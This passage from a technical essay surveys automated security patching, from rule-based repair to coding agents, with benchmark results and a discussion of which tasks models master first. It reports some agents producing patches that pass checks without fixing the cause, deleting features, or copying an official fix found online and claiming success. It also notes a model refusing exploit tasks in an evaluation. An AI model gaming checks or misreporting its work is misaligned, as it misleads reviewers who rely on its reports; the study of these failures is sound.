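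1. A sanitizer stops the program at the bad write. A hand-written rule for overflows turns the report into a condition that would have made the write safe.
2. The tool looks for earlier lines that affect the write, such as the one that reads `len`.
3. Symbolic execution carries the condition back to one of those lines and restates it in terms of the variables available there.
4. The tool builds a change that makes the condition hold, such as a new `if`.

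The condition covers every name length, not just the one in the proof, but it can still be incomplete. With a 30-letter proof, the sanitizer stops the program at `memcpy`, where the safe condition is `len <= 24`. A patch built from that condition alone would still let a 24-letter name write its closing zero one byte past the end of `buf`. The tool would need a second proof, with a name of exactly 24 letters, to derive `len < 24`.

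The condition also doesn't determine what the program should do with a name that is too long. The early return and the bounds check both satisfy it.

### From learned ranking to agents

Prophet, which Long and Rinard published in 2016, used hand-written rules to generate candidate patches and a model trained on past human fixes to rank them for testing. The order matters because the tool's first answer is the first candidate that passes the tests, and a wrong one may pass. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* reports that GenProg could not have generated the correct patches found by Prophet or by SPR, Prophet's predecessor, which lacked the learned ranking. Some of Prophet's advantage over GenProg therefore came from better hand-written rules.

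VulRepair (2022) generates patches with a language model instead of rules. The model learned from pairs of flawed and fixed functions to turn one into the other. It reproduced the original programmers' fix exactly in 44% of its tests. The pairs came from BigVul and CVEFixes, whose training and test sets overlap, so the model may have memorized some of those fixes. On the other hand, requiring an exact match undercounts correct fixes, because it rejects those that are written differently.

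In 2023, Pearce and colleagues found that general code models could together repair all the small, artificial examples in their study but had trouble producing working code for real historical flaws. The same year, Wu and colleagues tested such models on 50 Java vulnerabilities, and the best, an early OpenAI model called Codex (not the later coding agent of the same name), fixed about a fifth. Google's first report on using language models to patch crashes found by fuzzing gave a fix rate of 15%, according to Meta (2025). The models in all these tests are long out of date.

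Some patches failed because the model was given too little of the program's code. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta recalls asking a coding assistant 20 times to patch a flaw in Nginx. Only 5 of the patches compiled, because the code provided to the assistant lacked two type definitions. With those included, 18 of 20 compiled.

Agents reduce this problem because they can look up the definitions. In the review of security agents by Nie and colleagues, repair agents locate the fault, write the patch and test it in a single loop, so they try again if a build or replay fails. An agent working on `list_names` could also read in the documentation that long names are legal and so choose the bounds check, whereas GenProg and ExtractFix cannot use documentation.

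### What the benchmarks check

The strictness of the checks has a large effect on patching benchmark scores, though the benchmarks also differ in their flaws and agents. Meta's AutoPatchBench uses crashes that OSS-Fuzz found in C and C++ programs. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that a group of agents built automatically. Team Atlanta tested newer agents on the 63 planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) collects 112 old bugs whose fixes came with new tests. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects flaws that developers had fixed outside the functions active at the crash.

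| Test set | Flaws | Checks after the build | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPatchBench, easier subset, 2025 | 113 | Replay, fuzzing, comparison of program state with the developers' fix | about 11% |
| SEC-bench, as run by Shen and colleagues, 2026 | 300 | Replay | 97.3% |
| AI Cyber Challenge flaws, early 2026 | 63 | Project tests, replay, human review | about 71% |
| Le and colleagues, 2026 | 112 | Replay, project tests, developers' new tests | 60.7% |
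| PatchBench, 2026 | 213 | Replay of many proofs, comparison of outputs, project tests | 59.2% |

OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol earned both the 97.3% and the 59.2% scores. On PatchBench it stopped the original crash in 97.2% of cases, so a benchmark that only replayed the proof would have shown no difference between the two sets. PatchEval, another benchmark from 2025, extends such tests to Go, JavaScript and Python.

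Meta's case study shows how many patches each check removes. A simple patch generator running Llama 4 Maverick worked on the 113 flaws:

| Stage | Patches left |
|---|---|
| Compiled and stopped the original crash | 73 |
| Survived ten more minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Matched the developers' fix in the comparison of program state | 12 |
| Accepted by human experts | 5 |

The experts reviewed all 44 patches that survived fuzzing and accepted 5. The automatic comparison had passed 12 of the 44, including all 5 that the experts accepted. So it discarded no good patches in this small sample, but most of the patches it passed were wrong. The patch generator was weak by current standards. It assumed that the fault was in one of the functions on the crash trace (the list of function calls in progress when the program failed), and it couldn't browse the rest of the code.

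Newer models write better patches, but their scores on the weaker checks exaggerate how good the patches are. Le and colleagues ran three of Anthropic's models in the same agent framework:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' new tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
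| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The projects' older tests were almost no help, since about 95% or more of each model's patches passed them. The developers' new tests can reject correct patches, because a test written alongside one fix may require an error message or return value that another correct fix would not produce. The 32.7% figure therefore probably somewhat overestimates the share of wrong patches.

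Human reviewers found a similar but smaller share of wrong patches. Team Atlanta's members read all 630 patches that ten combinations of agent and model produced for the 63 contest flaws, and second reviewers checked 456 of them. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, compared with 38% for Claude Code in the earlier study. The best combinations fixed about 45 flaws, against 33 for Claude Code with a model from early 2025. Each combination ran only once, and those ranked next to each other often differed by only a few patches.

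### Why replaying the proof ranks agents badly

PatchBench shows most clearly how stronger checks affect a ranking. For each flaw, Shen and colleagues fuzzed the vulnerable program for 20 minutes to generate more test inputs. Inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the correctly repaired one became extra proofs of the flaw. Inputs that crashed neither became tests of ordinary behaviour, and an agent's patch had to produce the same output on them as the correct repair.

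| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all the extra proofs too | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
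| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. Across all 11 agents tested, checking patches only by replaying the original crash overstated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83.

Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, did worse than general coding agents running the same models. Shen and colleagues partly attribute this to designs suited to weaker models. For example, one of Atlantis's patching agents can change only one function, and RoboDuck stops the whole run if a patch fails to apply. A higher spending limit would not have helped the general agents much. Raising it from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 of the 213 flaws were not fixed by any agent.

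Shen and colleagues deliberately kept only flaws with a distant cause, which an agent is most likely to patch in the wrong place, so these percentages don't describe ordinary flaws. Their checks also missed some incomplete patches. When they read the patches that had passed every check, they found that about 7% of those from Codex and Atlantis still left part of the cause in place. The early return in `list_names` could also pass the comparison of outputs, because none of the ordinary messages used as input would contain a long name.

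### What wrong patches look like

The most common wrong patch in PatchBench is a local guard that doesn't cover every route to the flaw. Such guards account for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows how such a patch gets written.

Mruby compiles a Ruby program into simple instructions and runs them on a virtual machine. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into one array. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes passed 15 arguments without packing them. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read outside the permitted memory.

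The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but similar code for assigning to part of an array still read out of bounds. The new check could also hide the error, because if the first argument happened to be an array, the program would treat its contents as the full list of arguments and continue with the wrong data.

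A guard can also be too broad. In PHP, the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated an empty array as text. Le and colleagues compare two repairs. When the program reaches the dangerous code, the first repair rejects the call unless both values are text. It passes the replay and all of PHP's older tests, but it causes an error on `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call because PHP should accept a mix of a number and text. The developers' fix still accepts that call, and the test they added checks for this.

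Some agents patch a bug by removing the feature that contains it. Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, a tool that identifies types of network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections, a patch that Kali would also have found.

Team Atlanta sorted its 145 wrong patches by cause, counting some under more than one. The largest group, 55 patches, changed the program's normal behavior. Several agents correctly added a check for a null pointer but then made the function return early, which skipped work the program still needed to do. In 38 cases the patch treated a symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the error was a length that was one too high. In 28 the check was in the right place but too weak.

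Avoiding a few of the wrong patches required security knowledge. For a variant of a well-known flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, many agents restricted a dangerous kind of look-up to a list of permitted protocols, when the correct fix was to disable the look-up.

Comparing several patches for the same flaw helps somewhat. Team Atlanta gave another agent all the candidates that had passed the automatic checks and asked it to pick the best. The patches it chose were at least as good as the best single agent's, and three candidates were usually enough. A patch that repairs the cause tends to be easier to recognize when compared with one that adds guards around the symptom, but comparison can't help when every candidate is wrong.

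### When the agent already has the answer

Old flaws have public fixes, and an agent may know them or find them. To measure the first possibility, Shen and colleagues scored how closely each agent's patch for SEC-bench matched the developers' patch:

similarity = 0.3*T* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

*T* measures shared runs of code symbols in the two patches, and *K* does the same but gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. *S* compares the structure of the surrounding code, and *D* compares how data flows through it. A score above 0.75 counted as probable memorisation. On average, 25% of the agents' patches scored that high, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the flawed function and could not run anything.

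The 25% could include patches that the agents worked out for themselves. A missing length check often has one natural repair, and an agent that can test its patches is more likely to find it. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. The share of near-copies then fell almost to zero, which would be expected whether the agents had remembered the old fixes or worked them out, because those fixes no longer suited the new code.

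Looking up an existing fix is easier to prove, because it shows in the agent's log. One of the agents that Le and colleagues tested searched the web, fetched the official patch and cited its URL when it reported success. Another found an almost identical earlier fix in the project's history, where a sensible programmer would also have looked. None of the five language-model patching benchmarks that Le and colleagues surveyed fully controlled for such leaks.

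Faults in the test set-up can also lower an agent's score. In the web framework Fiber, an agent repaired the flaw and improved a test file, but the evaluation program could not insert the developers' test into the changed file and recorded the correct patch as a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one run. Telling the agent how to build and test each project raised the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%, but the share with patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. Because so many things can change a score, a difference of a few points between two published benchmarks means little.

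### Fixes that maintainers accepted

Acceptance by a maintainer is a different kind of evidence, because the maintainer is responsible for the code afterwards. By October 2025, Google DeepMind had spent six months developing CodeMender, an agent that writes security patches. Open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes by then, some in programs of up to 4.5 million lines, according to *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025). Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches maintainers refused, so a success rate can't be calculated.

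CodeMender is a hybrid system in which a language model writes the patch. To find a vulnerability's cause and test the patch, the agent can use a debugger, static analysis, fuzzing, a constraint solver and comparisons of the old and new programs. A second model looks for unintended differences. At the time, human researchers also reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, which can now send maintainers a patch with its report when it finds a memory error in a C or C++ project. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's tests, and that Google's engineers review the patches during the trial period. Projects that forbid code written by AI receive no patches. Kilian and Ingram do not report how many patches have been accepted.

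*Introducing Aardvark* describes how OpenAI's agent, since renamed Codex Security, studies a project, scans each change, tries to trigger any suspected flaw and attaches a patch for a person to review. The announcement doesn't report how many of those patches anyone accepted. OpenAI later claimed, according to TestingCatalog, that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. That figure includes findings in private code, and a finding can count as fixed even if the agent didn't write the repair.

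In the Patch the Planet programme, Trail of Bits' engineers use OpenAI's models on open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed changes in the first week, of which maintainers had merged 37. The changes included new tests, features and clearer messages as well as security fixes, and many were not security-related. Trail of Bits considers some of these its best contributions. OpenAI told SiliconANGLE (2026) that an engineer reviewed every finding before a maintainer saw it, so the 37 merged changes reflect human judgement as much as the models' ability.

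Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. For people who know the code that well, an accurate report may be more useful than a finished patch.

### Predictable repairs and broad ones

None of the benchmark results above includes a rule-based repair tool, so they don't show how one would score against current agents under the same checks. The case for rules is that their repairs are predictable. A template makes the same change everywhere it applies, so a maintainer who has checked the template and the conditions for using it knows in advance what every repair will look like. An agent may write a different repair each time. A mistake in the template would be repeated in every repair, but one correction would remove it everywhere.

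A solver can sometimes go further and prove that a repair is safe for every input. It could do so for `list_names`, because it would only have to show that an index stays below 24. But it would also prove the early return safe, because the proof covers only the overflow. Somebody would have to write down a requirement about Bo's name before a solver could check it.

Such a proof would still be valuable, because many of the agents' patches in PatchBench left another route to the same crash. ExtractFix's approach is meant to prevent this, but it would be hard to apply to many of those flaws. For the mruby flaw, the tool would have to carry a condition from the virtual machine back through the generated instructions to the compiler that produced them. An agent can read both the compiler and the virtual machine and notice that they handle the number 15 inconsistently, although the agent in that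 example did not.

The two approaches also combine well when the model decides where a rule should apply. CodeMender added annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library in which attackers exploited an overflow in 2023 to break into iPhones. The annotations give the compiler each buffer's size, and the compiler inserts a bounds check at every access. A missing or wrong annotation may cause a compilation error or a failed test, which CodeMender can correct. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made the 2023 flaw and most other overflows in the annotated code impossible to exploit.

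Like the binary hardening of 2016, this stops the attack without repairing the faulty calculation, so a malicious image may still crash the program. But the protection no longer depends on how well the model assesses any particular flaw. Missing permission checks, wrong colours and lost names have no equivalent annotation, because the compiler has no general rule for what the program should do. At present, someone has to either review an agent's patch for these flaws or write one themselves.

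## Whether the type of task predicts when learned models improve

A compiler can check that an index stays inside a buffer, but no tool can work out that a program should still print Bo's name. If models improve first at tasks that a machine can check, this difference would help predict which parts of the work they take over next. Improvement might also depend on how many examples a model can train on, how much code it has to consider at once, how long the task takes a skilled person, and how weak the competing rule-based tool is.

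### The argument for each predictor

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. The argument relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any automatic check can supply the score. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

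- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the score closely follows the quality of the solution
- the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them

A sanitizer provides nearly all of these for memory errors. It only passes or fails an input, but Wei notes that averaging over many problems gives a graded score. The usual checks on a patch are also fast, but their results match the patch's quality less closely. A model trained on those checks would get the same reward for the patch that drops Bo's name as for the one that keeps it.

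Part of the difference is logical, because one crashing input proves that a program has a flaw, but no number of test runs can prove that a patched program does what its owner wants on every input.

Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand, such as writing test cases that cover a problem well. PatchBench does this with its extra proofs and its comparison with the developers' fix, though only for flaws that somebody has already repaired. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei mentions essays that take longer to fact-check than to write, and curl's maintainers had the same trouble with invented bug reports.

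His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that these are easy to verify. But he says a benchmark without a good check would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare them with. His law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so he could explain any failure by saying the task was impossible. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes a similar claim in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He calls verifiability the "most predictive feature". His conditions are that a model can restart a task, try it many times and receive a reward, and a fuzzing harness meets all three.

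The availability of training examples should affect when models improve at a task, because models learn from examples. OSS-Fuzz has stored thousands of inputs that trigger flaws, and public repositories contain many security fixes. Models can also learn file formats from ordinary documents and published standards. Missing permission checks leave fewer examples to learn from, because little in the code marks where a check should have been.

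A task that requires reading less code should be easier because a model can overlook things in a long text, as the agents did when they missed the `nlmsg_new` leak.

Long tasks have more steps, and each step is a chance to fail. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person would need. For tasks that a model can't solve by guessing, the formula in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) amounts to

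odds of success = e^(β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)),

where *h* is the model's horizon, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how much length matters. On METR's own software tasks β is about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 23% of four-hour tasks.

A learned model can more easily overtake a rule-based tool on tasks where the tool performs poorly. For example, a model that solves half of all cases does better than a tool that solves a fifth of them, but worse than one that solves three quarters.

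### Six tasks and their first documented wins

The table grades six tasks on each predictor. The last column gives the earliest known test in which a learned or hybrid system beat a rule-based one on security flaws.

| Task | Oracle | Training examples | Code to hold in view | Skilled human time | Rule-based rival | First documented win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing inputs in C | Strong | Many | Some | Hours | Strong: 30 of 40 flaws | May 2026 |
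| Inputs with complex structure | Strong, except for hangs | Many | Some | Hours | Weak: 4 of 23 flaws | Summer 2025 |
| Flaws without a crash | Weak | Few | Much | Minutes to days | Weak: 17 of 105 flaws | 2026 or earlier |
| Sorting of alarms | Partial | Few | Much | Minutes to hours | Unmeasured | Not shown |
| Plausible patches | Strong | Many | Little | Hours | Weak: 18 of 105 bugs | Not shown |
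| Correct patches | None | Many | Much | Hours to days | Weak: 2 of 105 bugs | Not shown |

Most of the grades are judgements. Only the first entry for human time is based on a measurement, which found that experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. The figures for patches come from GenProg's results on ordinary bugs.

The evidence for complex inputs comes from the Java challenges in the AI Cyber Challenge. Theori's system earned 31.6 points for Java proofs, each worth at most 2 points, so at least 16 of its proofs were accepted, while plain fuzzing found 4 flaws. Some of Theori's proofs could have been for flaws that nobody planted, but the gap is too wide for such proofs to explain.

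On C code, no single contest system is known to have beaten plain fuzzing. Team Atlanta, the winner, found one flaw fewer than fuzzing did. FuzzingBrain V2 passed fuzzing's total in May 2026, but it had a different budget and its developers already knew the flaws, so it is uncertain whether such systems had overtaken fuzzing by then.

A looser measure, the number of crashing inputs found, would move the date back by at least five years, but Klees and colleagues showed that it is a poor measure of flaws. Musser and Garriott (2021), in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cite NeuFuzz, a fuzzer guided by a neural network. NeuFuzz found three times as many crashing inputs as a modified version of a leading fuzzer.

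The date given for flaws that don't cause a crash is probably too late. In the 2026 study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, IRIS beat CodeQL even with GPT-4, a model from 2023, so someone could have run the same comparison years earlier. No documented result shows a learned model beating rules on missing permission checks, which the study left out.

The security company Forescout gives a single example of why rules fail here. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found a way for an outsider to run commands through OpenNDS, software behind the login pages of public Wi-Fi. RAPTOR, a set of agents that starts from CodeQL and Semgrep warnings, missed it because those two tools can't follow complicated data flows between C code and shell scripts.

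RAPTOR also sorted alarms. Of 72, it discarded 66 and passed 6 to another agent, which rejected 4. The remaining 2 were real. Forescout mentions no check of the 66 discarded alarms, so this run does not measure recall. The run also did not compare RAPTOR with a rule-based filter. In 2026, Evident did better than an unfiltered list of warnings, but the static analyser Frama-C made Evident's decisions.

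Learned models have very likely overtaken the older rule-based tools at patching, though nobody seems to have run a rule-based repair tool and a modern agent on the same security flaws. Two simple agents using a model from early 2025 correctly repaired about half of the contest's flaws, while GenProg repaired 2% of a different set of bugs. Prophet, which used a trained ranking, did better than GenProg as early as 2016, but that comparison covered only ordinary bugs.

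### Becoming able is different from overtaking

When a model becomes able to do a task depends on the model and the task, but when it overtakes the older tool also depends on how good that tool is. In 2025, the best contest systems could trigger most of the C flaws, but a well-run fuzzer did about as well. Agents could already write many correct patches, but there is no record of them overtaking rule-based patching tools because nobody entered one in the contest.

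An easy automatic way to check answers affects both when models become competent at a task and when they overtake rule-based tools. Sanitizers give models a score to train on and let agents test their guesses, but fuzzers depend on the same sanitizers. A task that can be checked automatically is therefore likely to have a strong rule-based tool already. This may explain why models became competent on C crashes early but overtook fuzzers late.

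The strength of the competing rule-based tools sets the level that learned models have to pass, but it doesn't explain how fast the models improve.

### How well each predictor fits

The quality of the oracle is a poor predictor of when learned models overtook rule-based tools. It correctly predicts that they did so early on complex inputs. But they did so later on C inputs, where the oracle is equally good, and may have done so first on flaws that don't cause a crash, where the oracle is weak.

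The agents in the contest study produced far more plausible patches than correct ones, but this is weak evidence that the type of task predicts ability better, because every correct patch also counts as plausible and so correct patches could never have outnumbered plausible ones. The results of Le and colleagues allow a fairer test because they cover successive models. Between Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose by 12.5 percentage points, and the share that also passed the developers' new tests rose by 16.9 points. However, failures to stop the crash fell by 56%, while failures on the fuller check fell by 30%. Whether the easily marked task improved faster therefore depends on whether one measures the rise in the success rate or the proportional fall in failures.

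The supply of training examples can't explain why models' results differ between plausible and correct patches, because both draw on the same public fixes. The early classifiers trained on many thousands of labelled functions and still failed on PrimeVul. GPT-4, which trained mostly on general text and code, contributed more to finding Java flaws. Perhaps general code also counts as training examples, but then the supply is very hard to measure, because companies don't publish what their models train on.

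Considering less code helps a model only if that code contains the answer, and for the early classifiers it often didn't. The amount of code a model must consider looks like a more useful predictor within a single kind of task. All eight models that Forescout tested in 2026 found the flaws in two short programs, but only three found a serious flaw in an old version of OpenNDS, in a total of 5 out of 40 runs. The OpenNDS task was also harder in other ways, since Forescout had removed some of the easier flaws and accepted only those that let an attacker run code.

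Human time can't be tested as a predictor on the six tasks until someone times people doing them. METR's comparison suggests it may not work for all of them. Length predicted success well on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but the length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it. METR treats a horizon as meaningless when β is below 0.25 for most models, and no one has published a β for judging alarms or writing patches.

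The remaining predictor, how weak the competing rule-based tool is, fits best. On their separate test sets, the rule-based tools did far worse with complex inputs and with flaws that don't cause a crash than with crashing inputs in C, and models overtook the C tool last. But a weak tool is easier to overtake, so this predictor would look good even if the type of task had no influence on learning.

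### How little six cases prove

Only three of the six tasks have a date. Three dates can be ordered in six ways, so a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

Suppose all six had dates. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. With *d* as the difference between an item's two ranks, and no ties, the formula for six items is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (6 × 35) = 1 − Σ*d*² ÷ 35.

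With six tasks, ρ has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the two rankings can differ by no more than two swaps of neighbouring tasks, with no task in both swaps. Of the 720 possible orders, 12 have a Σ*d*² of 4 or less, which gives a ρ of about 0.89 or higher, and another 12 have an equally strong negative correlation. Together they make up 3.3% of all orders. Including the next value down, 0.83, raises the share to 5.8%.

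The oracle falls far short of that. From the best oracle to the worst, the tasks are C inputs, complex inputs, plausible patches, sorting, flaws without a crash, and correct patches. The order of overtaking is complex inputs, flaws without a crash and C inputs, followed by the undated tasks in the assumed order of plausible patches, sorting and correct patches. This gives a Σ*d*² of 16 and a ρ of 0.54. If flaws without a crash came before complex inputs, as the IRIS result suggests they might have, ρ falls to 0.37.

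Testing five predictors makes a chance match more likely. If all five were worthless and independent, the probability that at least one would reach 0.89 in either direction would be about 16%.

### What people expected in 2018 and 2021

Another way to judge such predictions is to look at old ones. In 2018 Brumley published a short table that listed abstraction, intuition and creativity as the strengths of people at hacking, and precision, brute force and scalability as the strengths of machines.

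He used "intuition" to mean choosing where to look in a program. Models now do a good deal of this. In OpenAI's Linux search, for example, agents chose which parts of the kernel to read. Machines now do some of the abstraction too. AFuzz recognised one compiler's error in a second compiler whose code looked different. But the agent that patched mruby at the point of the crash failed at this kind of reasoning.

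Brumley used "creativity" to mean inventing new classes of attack, such as the timing attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes to respond. He wrote that a machine looks only for the flaws that people have programmed it to look for. A language model doesn't need to be programmed with a list of flaws, but the flaws described in the published accounts of 2026 are mostly new cases of familiar errors, such as overflows, injections and missing checks. This part of his table has been accurate so far, though few of the searches were for anything else.

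Precision is still a strength of the rule-based tools, as the language models' mistakes with curl's encryption and C's integer arithmetic showed. Brumley also expected brute force to work best once a person had an intuition about where to look. Hybrid systems work the same way, except that a model suggests where to look.

Musser and Garriott reviewed the research on machine learning for cyber defence three years later. They rated four preventive tasks by their potential to change. Fuzzing and network penetration testing rated highest, at "medium-high", and sorting bug reports rated "medium". They didn't rate patch writing. They expected overall progress to be incremental unless machine learning had further breakthroughs.

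They were right to single out fuzzing, but they expected neural networks to learn from successful inputs and guide the search. The larger gains came instead from models that read the code and wrote harnesses, generators and starting inputs. They expected large language models to help with text, such as bug reports and decoy documents. They left out patches, which now looks like their biggest omission.

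Their overall forecast is harder to judge. Language models improved so much after 2021 that many people would call it a breakthrough, which would mean the forecast's condition was not met. They defined a transformation as something that either reduces the number of threats needing a human response or meaningfully alters how defenders work. Language models have met only the second standard. The maintainers of curl and Linux had more reports to deal with in 2026 than before, and the increase led curl to turn away all vulnerability reports for a month.

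According to the CSET report, several finalists in 2016 tried using machine learning to find flaws. Mayhem did not, but its team used machine learning to generate fake attack traffic that would waste rivals' time.

### The view that everything improves together

The type of task may matter much less than the model. A better general model reads code, plans and uses tools better, so it should do better at all six tasks.

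The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the longest series of measurements on security work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

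AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on general software tasks over a similar period. The two rates would probably have differed more if security work had depended on some special feature, so their similarity is fair evidence for the general view. But AISI's tasks consist of finding and exploiting weaknesses, with no patch writing or alarm sorting, so they can't show whether models are improving as quickly at defensive work.

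The most recent part of the trend is also uncertain, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its limit is higher than the test can measure. AISI adds that the time people take is an inexact guide to how hard a task is for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily finish others that people find hard.

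METR's comparison covers more kinds of work. In software, mathematics and science questions, models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in 2025, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. In September 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still reported similar trends but different levels across fields.

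These results suggest how the two views fit together. If two tasks improve at the same rate, a difference in level becomes a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the two horizons)

If one horizon is 50 times as long as another and both double every four months, the shorter one is about 23 months behind, close to METR's estimate that computer use was two years behind. If the horizon for writing correct patches were a quarter of the horizon for exploiting flaws, and both doubled every 4.7 months, patching would be about nine months behind. Both skills would then improve at the rate of general progress, and the type of task would determine which reached a given horizon first.

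The rates aren't always similar, though. Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months per doubling. It was the only case in METR's comparison that wasn't a benchmark, and METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always inexpensive to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Performance therefore improved most slowly on the one task that is expensive to check, as Wei would predict. But this is a single case, and driving differs from programming in many other ways.

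Forescout's tests are evidence against the idea that models improve first on tasks with a good automatic check (an oracle). In early 2025 Forescout asked more than 50 models to spot a flaw in each of two programs and to write a working exploit for each of two others. The failure rates were 48% and 55% for spotting flaws, and 66% and 93% for writing exploits. In 2026 all eight models tested spotted both flaws, but only four wrote the easier exploit and two the harder one. Exploits are easier to check automatically, because either a command shell opens or it doesn't, so by Wei's argument models should have improved at them first. A better explanation is that exploits take more steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a task of 5 steps succeeds 77% of the time and one of 30 steps only 21%.

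The 2025 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable. The 2025 sample included many weak models, while in 2026 Forescout chose strong ones and let them work as agents. One of the eight, GPT-5.3-Codex, refused to write exploits, so its failures on those tasks don't measure its ability. All eight passed the tasks that involved spotting vulnerabilities, so we can't tell from those tasks how much the newest models have improved at it.

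### What each view predicts next

| View | Where gains should come next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reliable oracle | Patching of flaws for which someone has built strong hidden tests | A model trained against such tests writes no more correct patches than one trained only on crash replays |
| Many training examples | Common flaw types in popular languages | Equal success on a new language with almost no public code |
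| Little code in view | Flaws whose cause and repair are in one function | Equal success on similar flaws whose cause is far from the crash |
| Short human time | Flaws that take experts a day, whatever their type | Timed experts, and a β near zero |
| Weak rule-based rival | Patching, and languages that fuzzers handle badly | A rule-based repair tool that matches agents on the same flaws |
| General progress | All six tasks, at similar rates | Several model generations that improve at stopping crashes but not at correct patches |

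Detecting missing permission checks would be the clearest test between two of these views. The task has almost no oracle, so Wei's argument implies that it will be among the last that models master. General rule-based tools can hardly detect these flaws, so the weak-rival view implies that the task will be among the first that models take over. Both views could be right if models find more of these flaws than any older tool but still miss most of them. To find out, researchers would need a set of real programs whose owners had written down who may see what.
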